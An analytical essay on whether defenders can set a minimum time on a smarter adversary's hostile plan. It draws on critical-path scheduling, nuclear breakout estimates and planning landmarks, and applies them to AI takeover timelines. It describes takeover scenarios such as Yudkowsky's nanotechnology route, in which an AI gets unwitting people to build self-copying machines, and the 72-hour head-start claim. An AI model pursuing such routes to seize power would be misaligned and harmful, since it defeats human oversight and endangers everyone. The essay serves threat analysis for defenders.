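# Can Analysts Bound How Fast a Smarter Adversary Could Act?

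## What it means to time an opponent's plan

Security analysts often have to estimate how long an opponent would need to carry out a hostile plan. Nuclear inspectors estimate how soon a state could turn its uranium into a weapon, and the people who guard a nuclear site estimate how many minutes an intruder would need to reach the vault. Some researchers now ask how many days or years an AI system's attempt to take power from human institutions would last. The usual method is to list the plan's steps, estimate how long each takes, and add up the times for those that must happen one after another.

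Defenders time an opponent's plan to learn how long they have to notice and respond. For that they want a minimum, a time the opponent cannot beat. An estimate of how long the plan will probably take is much less useful, because a defence built around a probable 300 days fails against an opponent who finishes in 45. An AI opponent may plan better than the people timing it, and people disagree about whether any minimum would still hold in that case.

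### The critical path method

The arithmetic comes from industrial engineering. In late 1956 the chemical company DuPont was looking for a way to schedule construction by computer. Morgan Walker, one of its engineers, took the problem to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand. Kelley and Walker (1959) described their method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. A planner lists every job in a project, gives each a duration, and records which jobs must finish before others can start. Jobs that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so the project lasts as long as its longest chain of dependent jobs, called the *critical path*. Kelley and Walker had called it the "main chain". Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, credit the name "critical path" to the developers of PERT, a similar method that the US Navy was using on its Polaris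 missile.

In an invented example, a rival company needs a factory. Design takes 60 days. Once the design is finished, the rival gets permits (90 days) and then puts up the building (120 days). A supplier also starts work when the design is finished, and takes 180 days to make and deliver the machines. Installation takes 30 days and needs both the building and the machines.

Analysts time the plan by working forward from day 0. A job's earliest start is when the last of the jobs it waits for can finish, and its earliest finish is that start plus its duration.

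| Job | Days | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 60 | nothing | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Permits | 90 | design | 60 | 150 | 0 |
| Construction | 120 | permits | 150 | 270 | 0 |
| Machine delivery | 180 | design | 60 | 240 | 30 |
| Installation | 30 | construction and delivery | 270 | 300 | 0 |

The factory opens on day 300. The last column lists each job's *float*, the number of days it can run late without delaying the opening. Installation cannot begin before day 270, so the machines, due on day 240, have 30 days of float. The other four jobs have none and make up the critical path, which takes 60 + 90 + 120 + 30 = 300 days.

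The rival gains nothing by speeding up the machine supplier, and speeding up the builders helps only until another chain becomes the longest. If the builders finish 50 days sooner, the opening comes only 30 days sooner, because the project then has to wait for the machines.

DuPont's experience gives some idea of how much time better planning can save on the same work. Overhaul shutdowns at its Louisville plant had averaged 125 hours. With the new method, the average fell to 93, a gain Kelley and Walker attributed mainly to better analysis. They expected to reach 78 by speeding up the critical jobs, about a tenth of the total. These are the inventors' own figures for one plant. Still, even with the practice of many such shutdowns a year, the Louisville staff had been taking about a third longer than they needed to.

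### A faster thinker and a different plan

Now suppose the rival thinks instantly. Design takes no time instead of 60 days, and the factory opens on day 240. Officials still take 90 days to process the permits, and builders still take 120 days to put up the building. As long as the rival keeps to this plan and the other jobs take as long as before, its intelligence saves only 60 days.

Then the rival buys a running factory, which takes 45 days. The analysts had timed each step of building one correctly. Permits do take 90 days and machines do take 180, but the rival did not need those steps because it did not have to build.

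The critical path method does not guard against this, because it starts from a plan that somebody has already chosen. Kelley and Walker separate planning, which means stating what jobs must occur and in what order, from scheduling, which puts those jobs on a calendar. Their first test project was a small mixing and packaging plant with a reactor too large for the opening in the second floor. Kelley and Walker recalled thirty years later that the engineers, while working out the sequence of jobs, had to choose between leaving a gap in the wall and dropping the reactor through the roof. The engineers decided to put the roof on after the reactor was in. The computer then found the shortest schedules for a plant built in that order, but it could not find a better order.

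Later models give the opponent some choice. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models a state developing a nuclear weapon and a defender with a limited budget for military strikes or embargoes. The defender first delays certain tasks. The state sees this and takes the quickest schedule left, so the defender looks for the delays that make that schedule as long as possible. The state may also switch between alternative technologies, such as different ways of enriching uranium. But the analysts write the list of technologies, so the model finds the quickest schedule only among the options they listed.

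A line of mathematics makes the consequence plain. Call the set of plans on the analysts' list A. Call the *plan space* P: all the plans that would in fact reach the goal, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If every plan on the list would work, A is a part of P, and therefore

shortest time over P ≤ shortest time over A.

Adding a plan to the list can lower the right-hand side but never raise it. In the factory case, the list at first held one plan and the right-hand side was 300. Adding the purchase lowered it to 45. The left-hand side may be lower still.

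### How defenders use the number

People who guard nuclear sites use a rule that compares an intruder's time with their own. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text, calls it the principle of timely detection. An alarm is useful only if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the response force needs to arrive. The last sensor on a route that meets this condition is called the critical detection point, and detection beyond it doesn't count in the evaluation. The whole site is then rated by its weakest route.

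The same rule works for the factory. Suppose a competitor needs 100 days to respond. To counter the 300-day plan, it must notice before day 200. By then the rival will have applied for a permit and ordered machines, both around day 60, and broken ground on day 150. If the rival could design the factory instantly, the plan would take 240 days and groundbreaking would come on day 90, which would still leave the competitor 150 days. But if the rival uses the 45-day purchase, a competitor that notices on the first day will still respond 55 days too late. A defender can cope with a somewhat faster opponent by watching for earlier signs, but an unlisted plan may remove both the signs and the time to respond.

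Nuclear inspectors assume a well-prepared opponent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already built every facility, tested every process and assembled all the non-nuclear components, and it excludes transport and final assembly. On those assumptions, converting highly enriched uranium metal into finished parts would take 7 to 10 days, and converting uranium enriched to less than 20% would take 3 to 12 months. The agency uses these times to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a theft or diversion. Because the estimates treat advance preparation as complete, a clever planner has fewer steps left to skip. Even so, the agency analyses the "plausible" routes by which a state could acquire the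 material, and people decide which routes are plausible.

The best-known public number of this kind is Iran's "breakout time", usually the time the country would need to make enough nuclear material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that policymakers like it because it sets a time frame for intervention. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, breakout time was at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). US intelligence estimated that the rest of the work on a weapon would also take about a year and assumed that it could be done in parallel, so the total was one year rather than two. By March 2022, a US official put the time needed to make the material at as little as one week. The estimate for the rest of the work was still about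 a year, so by critical-path reasoning the total had hardly changed, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Congress a figure of several months in 2023.

The one-year breakout figure also assumed a particular plan, in which Iran would use the enrichment plants it had declared to inspectors. The US government judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones, so the Congressional Research Service describes the figure as an incomplete measure of what Iran could do.

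### Bounds, floors and required steps

Much confusion in this area comes from calling several different things a "minimum time".

An *upper bound on time* is a claim that at least one workable plan reaches the goal within a stated time. "The rival can have a factory within 300 days" is an upper bound, and "within 45 days" is a tighter one. One workable plan is enough to prove an upper bound. A *lower bound on time* is a claim that no plan can reach the goal sooner than a stated time. "The rival cannot have a factory in under 300 days" is a lower bound, and a false one. Lower bounds are harder to prove because the proof must cover every possible plan, including those nobody has described.

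An *unbeaten time* is the shortest time anyone has found so far, with no proof that a shorter one is impossible. In the factory case, it fell from 300 days to 45 when somebody thought of the purchase. An unbeaten time is easy to mistake for a lower bound because the two look alike until someone finds a shorter time.

A *physical floor* is the least time that a named process can take under known physical law, whoever plans it. For example, a given mix of concrete in the factory's foundations needs a certain time to cure, even if the planner is a genius. But the floor for one process isn't necessarily a floor for the goal, since there may be a faster way to reach it. In the discussion printed with the 1959 paper, Kelley observed that a builder can pour ordinary concrete and wait a relatively long time, or pour quick-setting concrete and avoid most of the wait. A rival could also buy a finished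 building and not have to pour any concrete.

Many limits that look physical are set by customs or budgets. Kelley and Walker give each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take however much is spent. But on the first full-scale test, DuPont's engineers worked out crash durations by asking how many more workers each job could reasonably take, on a project authorised for a 40-hour week. A night shift might have finished the jobs sooner. The 90 days for permits in the factory example likewise depend on an office's habits.

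A *required step* is a step that every plan for the goal must include. None of the five jobs in the table is required for having a factory, since the purchase avoids them all. Some transfer of control is required, but that may take no longer than a signature. Which steps are required depends on how the goal is worded. If the rival must have a factory on a particular empty lot, buying an existing building elsewhere no longer counts, and some construction becomes required. Guards have an easier task because they can add required steps. The Sandia text models a site as rings around a target, and an outsider has to cross every ring. It treats employees separately because they may be able to bypass some protections.

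A physical floor on a step becomes a lower bound on the time needed to reach the goal when that step is required. Two such floors add together only if one step has to wait for the other. If nobody has shown that the step is required, analysts have only a *conditional bound*, a lower bound that holds only if a stated premise holds. In the factory example, if the rival must get permits, build and install, in that order and at these speeds, it needs at least 240 days, however fast it thinks. A competitor with good reason to believe the premise could rely on this bound.

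### The objection and the reply

The objection to timing a hostile AI this way is that analysts can time only the plans they can think of. A more capable mind may find a shorter one, as the rival did when it bought a factory. The analysts might see no error beforehand, because every duration they estimated could be correct. Longer lists and more careful estimates do not help, because the plan that matters is one no person would have listed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. People who take this view conclude that a timeline made by humans shows how fast a human planner could act, and that the AI's shortest time remains unknown.

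The reply is that any plan must be carried out in the physical world, where processes take time whoever directs them. Signals travel no faster than light. Cells need time to divide, and a machine that builds copies of itself needs time and energy for each copy. If seizing power requires a slow process, such as building up industry that can run without people, then defenders can know the minimum time it will take without knowing the plan. Calculations of the fastest industrial growth that physics allows are attempts to estimate that minimum. On this account, defenders need only find a slow step that all of an AI's possible routes share, not list every route, because even an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would have to wait for that step to finish.

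## The argument that a smarter planner has options analysts cannot list

The objection starts with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played much better than its programmers, so they could not have predicted all its moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, names this idea after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that nobody could write it.

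Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would choose its moves in order to win. The article contrasts it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. The spectator's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because a strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the spectator missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

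If a hostile AI is in a hurry and plans better than the analysts estimating its speed, they can expect it to finish at least as soon as the fastest workable plan they can find would allow, because it can find that plan too. They cannot infer from this how much sooner it might finish.

### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, extends the point from single moves to whole strategies. If an agent is uncontainable in a domain, people cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. The same agent can be containable in another domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player. An agent that is less competent than people overall may still be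 uncontainable, because it may surprise them by searching among options that they handle badly.

So the argument needs a premise about the domain in which an AI would seek power. Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* when it is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and when its known rules do not let them easily set absolute limits on what an agent can achieve. A minimum time is one such limit. Calling the world rich to show that analysts have no minimum time therefore assumes the conclusion, unless there are separate grounds for calling it rich.

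Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows, because real things interact with so many other real things. Someone who wants to win a real game of chess can bribe the opponent, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. As a working rule, he suggests assuming at least a one-in-three chance that people cannot contain a given superintelligence, unless its options are extremely narrow. The chess examples show that the real world offers more options than anyone would list. They are weaker evidence that nobody can set bounds on those options, since a bribe still takes time to reach the opponent.

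Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that a domain is rich only if more computing power yields better solutions. It describes a problem with one excellent solution that no feasible computation can find, where all the other solutions are equally poor. A far smarter agent might do no better than a human on such a problem. Some timing problems could be like this, because the shortest plan people know could already be the shortest that any mind could find.

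### The air conditioner and the lump of lead

In what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people do not. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run cold river water through it but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor.

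A plan that defenders wouldn't recognize as a threat even after seeing it is worse for them than one they merely failed to list. A competitor who had never thought of buying a factory would still understand the purchase on hearing of the negotiations, and could start to respond. If the rival were strongly uncontainable, the competitor might read the whole plan and dismiss it as nonsense.

Yudkowsky listed arguments for and against the strong form, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reprints the list in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). One argument in favour is that some domains are complicated and partly unknown. Yudkowsky's example is human psychology, where past discoveries of ways to exploit people were often very surprising. He also argues from history that people of the 10th century could not have contained people of the 20th, although both belonged to the same species, and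 he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

People know some domains very well, however. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can believe that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe so large shows no sign of aliens, also provides weak evidence that no agent can travel faster than light. If such travel were possible, distant civilisations could have reached us, and their absence would be harder to explain.

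The chemists' claim is a good model for a defensible limit because it covers only specific methods. Chemists can rule out making gold from lead by chemical means, but they cannot say how long a clever agent would need to get gold, because the agent could use other methods. Physicists have turned lead into gold with particle accelerators, in minute amounts, and anyone can buy gold.

The comparison between centuries confuses intelligence with accumulated knowledge. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes this objection in his 2026 essay *2023*. He imagines a baby who will grow up to have an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, and doubts that this person would invent all of modern science within a few decades. The comparison shows how badly people in the 10th century would have judged what was possible, but it is little help in estimating how soon something possible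 will arrive, since the air conditioner took about nine centuries. An AI would start from today's knowledge rather than Aristotle's, but it would still need time to discover what people have not yet learned.

Humans may still have a good deal to learn. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) argues that brains use so much energy that natural selection should have given humans little more ability than survival required. He also notes that every other species we can judge lacks the abilities needed to understand reality fully, and applies Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* cases that all turn out one way, the rule gives the next case a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of turning out the same. For a billion species, that makes it 99.9999999% likely that humans fall short too. Wolpert admits that the calculation is crude. It treats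 humans as just another species, though no other species has anything like our science. Even if he is right, what we don't know affects how fast an adversary could act only if it includes a faster method. New theories usually agree with old ones where the old ones were well tested, as Einstein's theory of gravity gives almost the same planetary orbits as Newton's.

### What a list of plans can prove

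The logical part of the objection holds whatever one thinks about intelligence. The earlier inequality compared A, the plans on the analysts' list, with P, the plan space. Now let C be all the plans that analysts could conceive, given unlimited patience, and write T(X) for the shortest time among the plans in a set X. If every conceived plan would work, C is a part of P, and therefore

T(P) ≤ T(C) ≤ T(A).

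More careful listing brings T(A) down towards T(C), but it cannot narrow the gap between T(C) and T(P), which is the one that worries Yudkowsky. That gap may be zero, because the inequality is "less than or equal to". A smarter planner may have a faster plan, but the inequality doesn't show that one exists.

Analysts can easily forget the condition that the plans work. If the owner of the running factory would refuse to sell, the 45-day purchase is in C but not in P, and the rival's real minimum could be far longer than 45 days. Listing plans can therefore make an opponent look too fast as well as too slow. If the owner would sell, 45 days is an upper bound on the rival's minimum time, even if there are plans nobody has thought of.

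A lower bound on time needs two premises:

1. Every plan that reaches the goal includes a certain step.
2. Nobody can complete that step in less than a stated time *t*.

Together the two premises imply T(P) ≥ *t*. Neither involves C, so a person who can't think of a single good plan could in principle still prove both.

Automatic planning software already uses this kind of reasoning. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves a task. In its example with toy blocks, block D sits on block C and the goal requires moving C, so every plan must include a point when nothing is on top of C. *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions* (Helmert and Domshlak, 2009) allows for alternatives: if every plan needs at least one action from a certain set, no plan can cost less than the cheapest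 action in that set. The same rule works for time, because a plan lasts at least as long as any action in it. If the only ways to get a factory were to build one in 240 days, buy one in 45 or lease one in 20, any plan that needed a factory would take at least 20 days.

In both papers, "every plan" means every sequence of actions from a finite list that somebody has supplied. Adding one action to the list can stop a fact from being a landmark. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that even with a complete list, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. In effect, the computer has to show that no plan avoids the fact.

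Programs get around this by analyzing an easier version of the planner's task, in which no action can undo earlier progress. If the planner still cannot reach the goal without a certain action, every real plan needs that action too.

A physicist can likewise assume that a superintelligence has perfect planning and unlimited money, then ask what known physical laws still forbid. This works for heat engines. An engine whose hot and cold sides have absolute temperatures *h* and *c* can turn at most 1 − *c*/*h* of its heat into work, which is 62.5% at 800 and 300 kelvin. The proof covers engines that nobody has yet designed, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* cites this limit among the reasons to think that people can predict a good deal about a superintelligence's energy supply. But the limit applies only to heat engines, and a planner who needs electricity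 can use wind turbines instead.

### The two premises in the factory example

The factory example shows why it is hard to satisfy both premises at once. The purchase avoids every slow step, and the one step every plan includes, the transfer of control, can be almost instant. This pattern is probably common, because when analysts describe a step more broadly, they can be surer that every plan includes it but can say less about how long it must take.

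If the factory must stand on a particular empty lot, every plan has to bring materials there, but this requirement sets only a weak lower bound on the time needed. Suppose the nearest usable materials are 500 km away. Trucks at 80 km/h would take a little over six hours, but aircraft are faster, and better aircraft would be faster still. The only speed limit that holds for every planner is the speed of light, which gives a lower bound of just under two milliseconds, too short to be useful to a competitor who needs 100 days to respond.

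A better bound would need a slower process that every plan must go through. The competitor might know, for example, that the rival needs a factory for a patented product, that no existing plant can make it, and that any such plant needs a crystal part that takes 60 days to grow. Then 60 days is a conditional bound. Its weak point is the claim that every plant needs the crystal, and a smarter rival would probably look first for a way to build one without it.

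### Predicting actions and predicting durations

Yampolskiy offers a proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. The proof generalizes the Deep Blue argument. It is about predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

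The proof is a little too strong. A person can predict a perfect player's move in tic-tac-toe when only one move avoids a loss, and *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. The proof is more convincing as a claim about predicting all of an agent's decisions in domains where it can outperform people.

This argument does not apply to how long a plan must take. Someone who proved that no plan reaches the goal in under 30 days would not have to be as smart as the superintelligence, because they might still be unable to produce a plan that works, let alone the best one. Similarly, a chess beginner who cannot predict White's first move can still show that it will not be checkmate, however strong White is, because none of the 20 possible opening moves gives check.

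Other impossibility results have the same limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI that learns its environment has changed in some unspecified way. The AI might interpret the change in any way, so outsiders provably cannot predict its choices in any context. The theorem concerns which option the AI will prefer, not how long that option takes to carry out. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this type and found that some rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the theorems proved by deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, which a defender may not need.

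Yampolskiy's paper itself contains the start of the reply from physics. It quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested narrowing down an unpredictable future by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason similarly in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say it is difficult to predict which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but easier to predict that it would operate close to the physical limits. If so, those limits are worth calculating, although a short minimum time would be bad news for the defender.

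### The reply that intelligence is not omnipotence

Ball accuses many people in AI safety of assuming, without argument, that a superintelligence will be able to do a thing because it is a superintelligence. He answers that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence", and gives the example of a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He argues that nobody could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years in less than 50 years. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no calculation reaches the result sooner than the process itself. Ball also argues that science and business depend on experiments, which take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. Some knowledge, like that held collectively by the staff of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, isn't written down anywhere for an AI to read.

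Chaos makes the argument more exact, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error starts at size *e* and multiplies by ten every two days, it reaches a size *E* that spoils the forecast after 2 × log₁₀(*E*/*e*) days. Each tenfold gain in precision adds two days, so instruments a million times as precise add only twelve. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *The Power of Intelligence*, point out that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days, and that no mind could remove all of the uncertainty. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead it can predict.

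These limits are real, and they support the premise that a certain step takes a certain time, but they don't show that every plan includes that step. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay answered that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. One of them noted that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is controllable. On Ball's planet, someone who needs water in a particular place could dig a canal instead of predicting where a river will flow.

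A planner may also need only rough forecasts. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the fine detail. Ball's example requires the exact position of every river, and few plans to seize power would need such precision.

Ball argues that taking over the world would require too much capital, too much hidden knowledge and too many dealings with unpredictable systems and human overseers, and that this combination would defeat even an AI without safeguards. This is a claim about every plan, but he supports it by describing the difficulties of the plans he can imagine, so the objection about unlisted plans applies. An AI would need only one plan that works before anyone stops it, which would not require omnipotence.

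### Who has to prove what

An episode description from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives both sides of the argument. Some people point out that nobody, however smart, can do physically impossible things. Others reply that everything looks physically impossible to a mind that isn't smart enough. For example, a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

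The chimpanzee feels safe because nothing has reached it so far, which is the same evidence analysts have when they treat an unbeaten time as a limit. The claim that no signal travels faster than light has stronger support, because it rests on a theory that physicists have tested in many ways. The chimpanzee example therefore counts heavily against the argument that a faster plan is impossible because we can't think of one, but only slightly against the argument that it would break a well-tested law.

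Security engineers usually put the burden of proof on the defender. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, a character proposes encrypting a computer's password file. The expert, Coral, objects that if the computer can decrypt the file, it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may steal that too. The first character replies that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral considers this only ordinary paranoia, because as long as the system can reconstruct a password, somebody might trick it into doing so.

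An analyst who adds up the steps in a hostile plan and treats the sum as a minimum is making the first character's mistake. Requiring an attacker to steal two things lengthens the attack that the defender imagined, but it may not lengthen another one. Systems usually protect passwords by storing only a scrambled version from which the computer cannot recover the original. This removes a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has described.

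This rule does not justify believing every claim about speed. *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start, an idea similar to Yudkowsky's scenarios of molecular nanotechnology. The claim that 72 hours is enough sets an upper bound on the time needed. Supporting it requires a workable plan, or at least some reason to think one exists, and people's inability to list all the AI's options is not such a reason. Someone who says the AI needs at least a year must likewise show which year-long process no plan can avoid. Without either proof, analysts should give a range, from the best lower bound anyone has established to the fastest plan that anyone knows would work.

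*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to learn more about the upper end of that range. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs may become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It recommends choosing one technology, defining it concretely, stating assumptions about the AIs (such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control), and then estimating how long they would take to build it.

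Epoch AI argues that analysts can put an upper limit on how quickly a superintelligence could build a technology, in the sense of the longest it would need, even if nobody can model the superintelligence itself. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, could build the technology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too. The smarter AIs could use the same plan, so their shortest time would be the same or less. This assumes that they have at least the same resources and freedom to act. For example, a smarter AI on an isolated computer may be unable to carry out plans that a less capable AI with a fleet of robots could.

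The inference works in only one direction. If the expert-level AIs would need ten years, the smarter ones might need ten years or one. Epoch AI claims no more than this, and says a negative result would help people find the assumptions they disagree on.

One of its historical examples shows the same difference between predicting what will work and predicting what won't. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He also concluded that solid fuels like gunpowder would not be enough. He was right about liquid fuel, but in 1961 NASA's Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone, using much better propellants than gunpowder.

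If an estimate like Epoch AI's came out at 45 days for expert-level AIs to carry out a hostile plan, a defender who needs 100 days to respond would be too slow, whatever else a superintelligence might think of. But an estimate of 300 days would not show that 100 days is fast enough, because a superintelligence might think of a faster plan.

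## Studies that assess named routes to AI takeover

The best-known scenario for a very fast AI takeover comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* and relies on nanotechnology. In it, an AI designs new molecules and gets unwitting people to make them. The molecules form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

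### Yudkowsky's "lower bound"

Yudkowsky calls this plan his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He means a lower bound on capability, since a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better. If the plan works and takes *d* days, it also sets an upper bound of *d* days on the time the AI needs.

Yudkowsky gives no value for *d*. *Contra EY* (2022), an essay that appeared about a week after his, notes that he implies a rapid attack without stating a timeline. His scenario ends with everyone dying within the same second, but the design and construction before that could take weeks or decades, so even if the whole scenario is accepted, it shows only that an AI could win, not how soon.

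An upper bound also requires a plan that works. Nobody has built a machine like the ones in the scenario, so nobody has shown that this plan would work.

### The case for slow trial and error

*Contra EY* objects that the AI would have to invent all this without the trial and error that human inventors need. The essay begins with some quick projects. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these teams were building on decades of earlier work, and newer technologies took much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Forty years passed between Einstein's paper on relativity and the atomic bomb, and 36 between the first synthetic mRNA for vaccines and the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine. The essay groups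 self-copying nanomachines with these newer technologies and concludes that they would take an AI 30 years or more, however smart it was.

No one has beaten any of these times, and some include years when hardly anyone was trying. The United States tested an atomic bomb about six and a half years after physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, so the bomb took either 40 years or less than seven, depending on the starting point. The essay lists the mRNA vaccine in both of its groups, at 45 days and at 36 years. The better figure for estimating how long an AI's plan would take depends on how much of the work people have already done when the AI begins.

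The essay's argument about equipment is stronger. No factory runs entirely without people, and even a highly automated one makes a narrow range of products until somebody refits it. An AI that wanted to make something new would have to wait for parts and refitting, whether it hacked the factory, bought it or persuaded its owner. A commenter quoted in *Contra EY* points out that making a computer chip from raw materials takes about 14 to 24 weeks. The commenter can easily imagine a superintelligence shortening this, but doesn't know whether it could get down to ten weeks or to one. A defender would need to know the shortest production time that is physically possible.

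The 30-year figure also depends on whether the AI intends to survive. If it does, it has to replace the millions of people who keep its power stations and chip factories running. *Contra EY* grants that an AI with no interest in surviving could skip that work and might act much sooner. It answers that people could already carry out some of these plans without any AI, and that the others would need decades of new research. But an AI would not need 30 years of research to carry out a plan that people could already carry out.

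In the early 2000s, a group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to develop nanotechnology of roughly this kind, a machine that would assemble objects atom by atom from diamond-like materials. Its plan had four stages, with the first three due by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. The group's publications were all theory or computer simulation. The only experimental team to join was led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team spent ten months trying to get clear images of a diamond surface, got a few poor ones, and then switched to silicon, which went much better. The theorists had worked out in detail which tool would best place carbon atoms on diamond, but without good images nobody could tell whether such a tool had worked.

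This history is good evidence against trusting an upper bound based on theory alone, since a plan can look complete on paper and still fail at a step no theorist anticipated. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The history is weak evidence for a minimum time, because the group had less money than it wanted and its only experimenters gave up on diamond within about a year. A better planner might have started with silicon, or with biological molecules, which already build complicated machines inside every cell.

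### Replacing tests with thought

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general objection in their book's online supplement, on the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They agree that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour choosing items, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

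Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could shorten the time it spends on physical tests. Existing observations may already contain the answer that a test would give. If not, the AI may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests at once instead of a single careful one. It could combine several tests and separate the results afterwards, which makes sense when extra analysis is easier for it than waiting. It could also skip the tests by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

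One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The project shows how much faster a slow process can become, but also that improving the process takes time, since researchers worked for about 11 years before they reached that speed.

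Their other main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that the Sun's gravity bent starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that physicists had waited eight years for this test but had not needed it, because the theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated the bending and got half the correct angle. He corrected this in 1915 by completing the theory, without a new experiment.

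Reasoning could replace the eclipse observations because astronomers had already recorded Mercury's position for centuries. No comparable records of diamond surfaces existed when Moriarty's team began. How much testing an AI could skip therefore depends on what people have already measured, which varies greatly from one technology to another.

The two sides disagree about how many tests a project must run one after another (*n*) and how long each test takes (*t*). The project will last at least *n* × *t*. With 1,000 tests of 11 days each (both figures are invented), it would take 30 years. An AI that could skip nine tenths of the tests and run each of the others in a third of the time would finish in about a year. *Contra EY* infers 30 years from past inventions without estimating either number. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways to lower both numbers but do not show how low they can go, and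 they concede that even brilliant minds would sometimes have to wait for results.

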